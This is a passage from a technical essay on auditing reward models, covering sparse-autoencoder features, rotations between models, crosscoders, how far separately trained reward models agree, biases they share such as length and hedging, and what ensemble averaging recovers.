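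Choosing different directions can even change a coefficient's sign. Suppose the reward head's projection onto such a plane is (0.5, 0), and the projection of a response's hidden vector is (1, 2). One SAE might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might use the same directions rotated by 45 degrees.

| | Coefficients | Activations | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original directions | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
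| Turned by 45 degrees | 0.35 and −0.35 | 2.12 and 0.71 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 0.5 |

Only the second scorecard contains a penalty, although both score the same response with the same reward model. The plane's total contribution doesn't depend on the directions used to describe it, so an auditor can compare that total between SAEs even if the separate coefficients don't match.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling the features of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the features that recurred most often and briefly training the result. The new dictionary reconstructed the hidden vectors about as well as an ordinary one. For a reward model, this method would make the list of features depend less on one SAE's seed, but it would require training several SAEs.

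### Features across nine language models

When the networks themselves come from separate training runs, their axes differ too. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studied nine versions of the language model Pythia-70m trained with different random seeds. An SAE trained on one version failed on the others. In the later layers, its reconstruction was worse than replacing every hidden vector with the average.

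McCann then ran the versions on the same texts and calculated the rotation that best aligned one version's hidden vectors with another's. With this rotation, the SAE from the first version explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the others. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so for models like these, the raw cosine between two reward heads would be close to zero whatever the heads rewarded. Because a head is also a direction, an auditor could apply the rotation to one head before comparing it with the other.

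A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features have the same meaning. McCann also trained a tiny model on sequences of brackets, and the SAE explained 98% to 99% of the variance of the rotated vectors from other versions of the model. But it explained nearly as much, 94% to 98%, for random noise with the same mean and covariance as the hidden vectors. An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors well even when its features correspond to nothing in them.

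A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both versions. For Pythia-70m, the average correlation between activations was 0.01 to 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. Even with the rotation, only 15% to 51% of the features had a correlation above 0.5. The match was worst in the last layer, where a reward SAE is usually placed.

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each version and compared the feature directions without rotating them. In the middle layers, at least 99% of the features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5. Such partners should be rare if the axes differ by a random rotation. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and stayed close to them because they were trained on only about 65,000 tokens. Paulo and Belrose suspect a similar problem in an earlier comparison of Gemma-2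 layers, because all of those SAEs started from the same seed.

McCann also tested steering vectors, which are directions added to a hidden vector to change a model's behaviour. He built three from one version of Pythia-70m, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to the other versions. They changed the other versions' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but he measured only the size of the change, which can't show that the vectors had the opposite effect. His abstract says that the rotation makes steering vectors transfer, but he tested them only without it.

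Reward models that start from the same pretrained model should be much easier to compare, because they inherit its axes. McCann cites earlier work in which SAEs for a base model usually also worked on its chat version. Behaviour also seems to depend on the pretraining run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that changing the pretraining seed affected which harmful prompts a model refused far more than changing the seed for later safety training. Matching features is therefore likely to be hardest between reward models from different developers, who usually start from different pretrained models.

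### One dictionary for several reward models

An auditor can avoid matching features by training a single dictionary on several reward models at once. For two models, the SAE reads both hidden vectors for the same text and produces one list of activations, but each feature has a separate direction in each model. Leaving out the baselines and errors,

h₁ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ₁ and h₂ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ₂

In such a dictionary, called a crosscoder, feature i has the coefficient w₁·dᵢ₁ in the first model and w₂·dᵢ₂ in the second. Both coefficients multiply the same activation, so rescaling the feature changes them by the same factor. The auditor can therefore compare them once the two rewards are in the same units.

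Forcing a feature's activations to be the same in both models can hide a difference that depends on context. Suppose one reward model represents all refusals the same way, while the other has a direction only for refusals of harmful requests. A large crosscoder could have separate features for refusals of harmful and harmless requests and give each the right coefficient in both models. A small one might have only one refusal feature, whose coefficient in the second model would be an average over the two kinds of request.

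The features can also come from outside the reward models. An SAE trained on text embeddings, like those of Movva and colleagues, could describe responses for any number of reward models. An auditor could then regress each model's reward gaps on the same features and compare the coefficients, even without access to the models' weights. But the coefficients would show only correlations, as in the regressions on human choices.

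### Matching features by when they are active

If each reward model already has its own SAE, the auditor can run all the models on the same texts and pair the features whose activations correlate most strongly. Rotating or stretching the axes doesn't affect these correlations, so the method works for models whose hidden vectors have different lengths.

Rare features are hard to match between training runs. In GPT-2, the unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average. A reward SAE is usually applied to one token per response, so at that rate a set of 10,000 responses would contain only about 18 examples of such a feature.

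Matches also depend on the choice of texts. If every accurate answer in the set is formal, an accuracy feature in one model can perfectly match a formality feature in the other. Including edited responses that are accurate but informal would separate the two.

The auditor needs to know how much the SAEs contribute to a difference in coefficients before attributing it to the reward models. Training two SAEs with different seeds on the same reward model would show this. If the coefficient of refusal is 0.2 in one SAE and 0.4 in the other, a coefficient of 0.3 in a second reward model is no evidence that the two models treat refusals differently.

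Comparing only matched features would make coefficients look more universal than they are, because features that exist in just one model would be left out. An auditor should therefore also calculate how much of the variation in each model's reward comes from unmatched features. If they account for half of it, the comparison covers only the other half, even if the matched features' coefficients agree perfectly.

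## How far separately trained reward models agree

Researchers can also compare reward models without matching features, by scoring the same responses with several models and checking whether a property affects the reward in the same way in each. Similar accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't show this, because two models can give the same response a higher score for different reasons and then disagree about a new kind of text.

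### Twenty-five reward models from the same comparisons

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ when only the random seed changes. They pretrained T5, an older language model from Google, five times at each of three sizes. The seed determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, with a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models of each size for each task. Tasks included judging summaries of Reddit posts and judging replies from Anthropic's HH data.

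The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% on the summaries and 69.2% on the replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

The models differed much more when choosing among new responses. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. This is a demanding test, since several of the 16 may be nearly tied for first place, and two models that picked at random would agree only once in 16. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen response well below the model that chose it did, while models from the same pretraining run gave closer scores. All the reward models were trained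 on the same preference data, so part of what a reward model scores highly must come from its pretraining seed.

As a language model was trained by reinforcement learning on one reward model's scores, the 25 reward models agreed less and less on how to rank its summaries, especially when the penalty for diverging from the original language model was weak. Training made the summaries less like the ones annotators had compared, so the comparisons no longer determined how to score them.

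### How two features trade weight

When two features usually occur together, like accuracy and formality in the earlier example, a reward model can give one more weight and the other less and still fit the training data almost as well. Suppose annotators value length and a confident tone equally, so that each should have a coefficient of 1. In 95% of the training pairs, one response is both longer and more confident than the other, by one unit each. In the remaining 5%, one response is longer and the other is more confident, so annotators choose each response half the time. Three reward models would perform as follows.

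| Length coefficient | Confidence coefficient | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86.2% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 86.2% | 0.40 |
| 0 | 2 | 86.2% | 0.40 |

In the 95% of pairs where the features occur together, every model has a reward gap of 2 and predicts the annotators' choice correctly 88% of the time. In the other 5%, every model is right half the time. The models therefore have the same accuracy and nearly the same loss.

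If a language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, with length and confidence varying independently, the second reward model picks the longest answer and the third picks the most confident. They therefore pick the same answer for only one prompt in 16 on average. Small differences between training runs could cause large disagreements like this. With enough comparisons and training, both models should move towards coefficients of 1 and 1, which give the lowest loss. Eisenstein and colleagues found results that fit this explanation, but they didn't measure coefficients, so other differences between the models may have contributed.

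Correcting a bias toward one feature can also increase the coefficient of another. If developers force the length coefficient to zero and retrain, the best coefficient for confidence rises from 1 to ln(0.862/0.138) = 1.83, because the more confident response wins 86.2% of all pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens in real reward models, and that sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and expressed confidence are the features most likely to replace length. An auditor could then find a larger coefficient for confidence in the corrected model even though the annotators' opinion of confidence had not changed.

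### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma) as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

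Two of the reward models came from the same developer, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to answers like "love" and "wonder". The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest to fragments of computer code.

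Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with people by having the models score about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, this means that two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed on about 65%.

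So the reward models share some preferences that these visitors don't, although the visitors aren't a representative sample and the site also showed them pictures. One of these shared preferences looks like an error. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, but the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses. A reward model trained on such data could learn to penalize these names even where they are harmless.

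The effect of a word's sentiment depended on the prompt. Positive words scored higher as answers to "the greatest thing ever", and negative words tended to score higher as answers to "the worst thing ever", as they would with a sensible judge. The pattern was weaker for the second prompt, where only five of the ten models were significantly more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones. Even so, a preference that many reward models share on one prompt may not hold on another.

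### Changing only the base model

Public reward models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why they disagree. In the sample that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, for example, the only models with 27 billion parameters were built on Gemma. The team therefore also trained its own reward models.

Across 27 positively worded prompts, the public Llama-based reward models ranked words for agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based ones did. The Gemma-based models ranked words for communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher than the Llama-based ones did. The pattern reversed for 27 negatively worded prompts. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

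In both families, more of the top-scoring tokens were communion words, such as "love", than agency words, such as "success". On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama-based ones. The families differed more in the size of this gap than in its direction.

In the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork data, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Changing the data source made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to overcome it. Reward models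 built on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma reward models after that many comparisons.

The gap was already present in the language models before any reward training. In all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma chat model, the Llama model leaned towards "freedom" and the Gemma model towards "love". The reward models therefore probably didn't differ by chance, but the experiment used fixed random seeds, so it can't show how much two runs on the same base model would differ. One-word answers to questions about values are also an unusual test. Preference data may contain little information about how to rank them, so the base model could influence their scores more than it would for ordinary replies.

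The "base model" that a reward model is built on also includes any training its developers did after pretraining. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B from different stages of training. After the same reward training, a reward model built on the version with only pretraining was right on 64.7% of the safety comparisons in RewardBench, while one built on a version already fine-tuned to follow instructions was right on 84.9%.

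### Changing the data or the objective

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley-Terry reward models from different base models on two mixtures of preference data. The Skywork mixture helped more with safety and staying on topic, while the Tulu mixture helped more with factual accuracy. In mathematics, the base model mattered much more than the data, and reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than some built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

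These results measure accuracy, which isn't the same as a feature's effect on reward. A reward model could improve on safety because it rewards refusals more or because it recognises harmful requests better. Malik and colleagues also report only the best run across seeds and training settings for each combination of base model and data, so the results don't show how much the seed matters.

One study used 17 reward models to train the same language model and found that accurate reward models aren't interchangeable. Some of the most accurate gave poor results because they came from a different line of base models than the language model. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning also gave poor results.

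A feature's effect can be the same across pretraining seeds but reverse when the task changes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model with reward models for summary quality, its summaries grew longer. With reward models for factual consistency, they grew shorter and contained fewer numbers. Within each task, the direction of these changes was the same for all five reward models, which had different pretraining seeds. An auditor who compared only seeds might conclude that length has the same effect in every task.

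In that comparison, the quality models learned from pairs and the factuality models from labels on single examples, so the objective changed along with the data. I know of no experiment that isolates how the objective influences a property's effect on reward. Ahrabian and colleagues came close by training 40 base models in two ways, with Bradley-Terry on preference pairs and by predicting ratings of attributes such as correctness. But the labels, learning rates and number of passes over the data also changed, and the researchers measured only accuracy. Under both objectives, some base models beat Llama models of similar size by up to about 14%.

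### Biases that several reward models share

*One Bias After Another* tests the same properties in five reward models. Three come from Skywork and share a training pipeline but have different base models. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft.

The researchers tested length by measuring how often each model scored a correct maths solution above an incorrect one, then replacing the correct solution with a version almost three times as long. They tested hedging by starting the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested agreement by taking questions that the model answered correctly and having the user suggest a wrong answer. The table shows the change in accuracy for the first two tests and how often the model agreed with the user in the third.

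| Reward model | Longer answer | Hedged answer | Sides with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | −9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 31% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58% |

Length is the best-known bias of reward models, but it affects reward in opposite directions in the older model and the four newer ones, apparently because the newer models' developers overcorrected for it. An effect that held across older reward models may therefore disappear or reverse once developers know about it. The models also differ on option order. DeBERTa favours the last option in a question over the first, and the others do the reverse.

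The penalty for hedging is a better candidate for a universal effect, since it has the same sign in all five models. The three Skywork models use different base models but the same pipeline, and the effects in the table differ among them only in size, not in sign. Siding with a mistaken user also occurs in all five models. The evidence for this is weakest for DeBERTa, which abandoned its correct answer in about 40% of cases even when the user suggested that same answer. Any change to the prompt may simply have made its choices less reliable.

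But the hedging figures are averages over four datasets, and the effect reverses in one of them. The Allen Institute model preferred the hedged version of an incorrect answer only 5.6% of the time on maths questions, but 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. On the PlausibleQA questions that the model got wrong, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer only 23.5% of the time, so hedging helped correct answers too. The Skywork models preferred the direct version on 79% to 87% of the questions that they got wrong. Hedging therefore has opposite effects in different reward models on these questions, although the signs in the table are uniform.

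### What averaging recovers

If separately trained models make different errors, averaging them should cancel the errors and leave what the models have in common. In the example of length and confidence, averaging the two lopsided models gives coefficients of 1 and 1, exactly what the annotators wanted. More generally, a feature's coefficient in model m can be written as

ωₘ = β + s + εₘ

where β is the coefficient that would match people's preferences, s is an error that all the models share, and εₘ is an error specific to one model. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the variance of εₘ to a fifth but leaves s unchanged.

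Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by using the average score of an ensemble of five reward models to pick the best of several summaries. A larger T5 reward model then compared the pick with an ordinary output of the language model. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining seeds. Averaging therefore helped more when the models were more varied. The larger T5 model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and may share their errors, but a separate judge based on Google's PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles.

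Some ensembles use the median or minimum score instead of the average, to guard against a single model that scores a bad response highly. This requires an extra step, because the arbitrary constant added to each model's scores for a prompt can change which response has the highest median, but not which has the highest average. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the scores of the two responses in each pair to sum to zero.

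The ensembles did not remove the shared errors. In the HH data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were in a list format. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models and with their ensemble. So a bias can survive averaging even when some models have it less than others. With the ensemble, the summaries also doubled in length and copied much more from the original posts. Using disagreement between the models as a warning wouldn't have helped much, since they mostly agreed.

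Developers can also average the models' weights instead of their scores, which yields a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than one member. This makes sense only if the models use the same axes. In the earlier toy example, flipping one axis turned the head (0.6, −0.8) into (0.6, 0.8) without changing any score. The average of the two heads is (0.6, 0), which gives wordiness no weight although both models penalise it. Developers therefore average the weights of models that start from the same pretrained network, but these models also share whatever they inherited from it. For instance, averaging reward models built on one Llama model would probably not remove that model's leaning towards agency.

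Averaging across developers brings in more variety, but the result may not be a component that the models share. In the table of five reward models, the average change is −4.8 points from a longer answer and −22.6 from hedging. Hedging lowers the reward in all five models, but the length average comes mostly from one large positive effect offsetting four negative ones.
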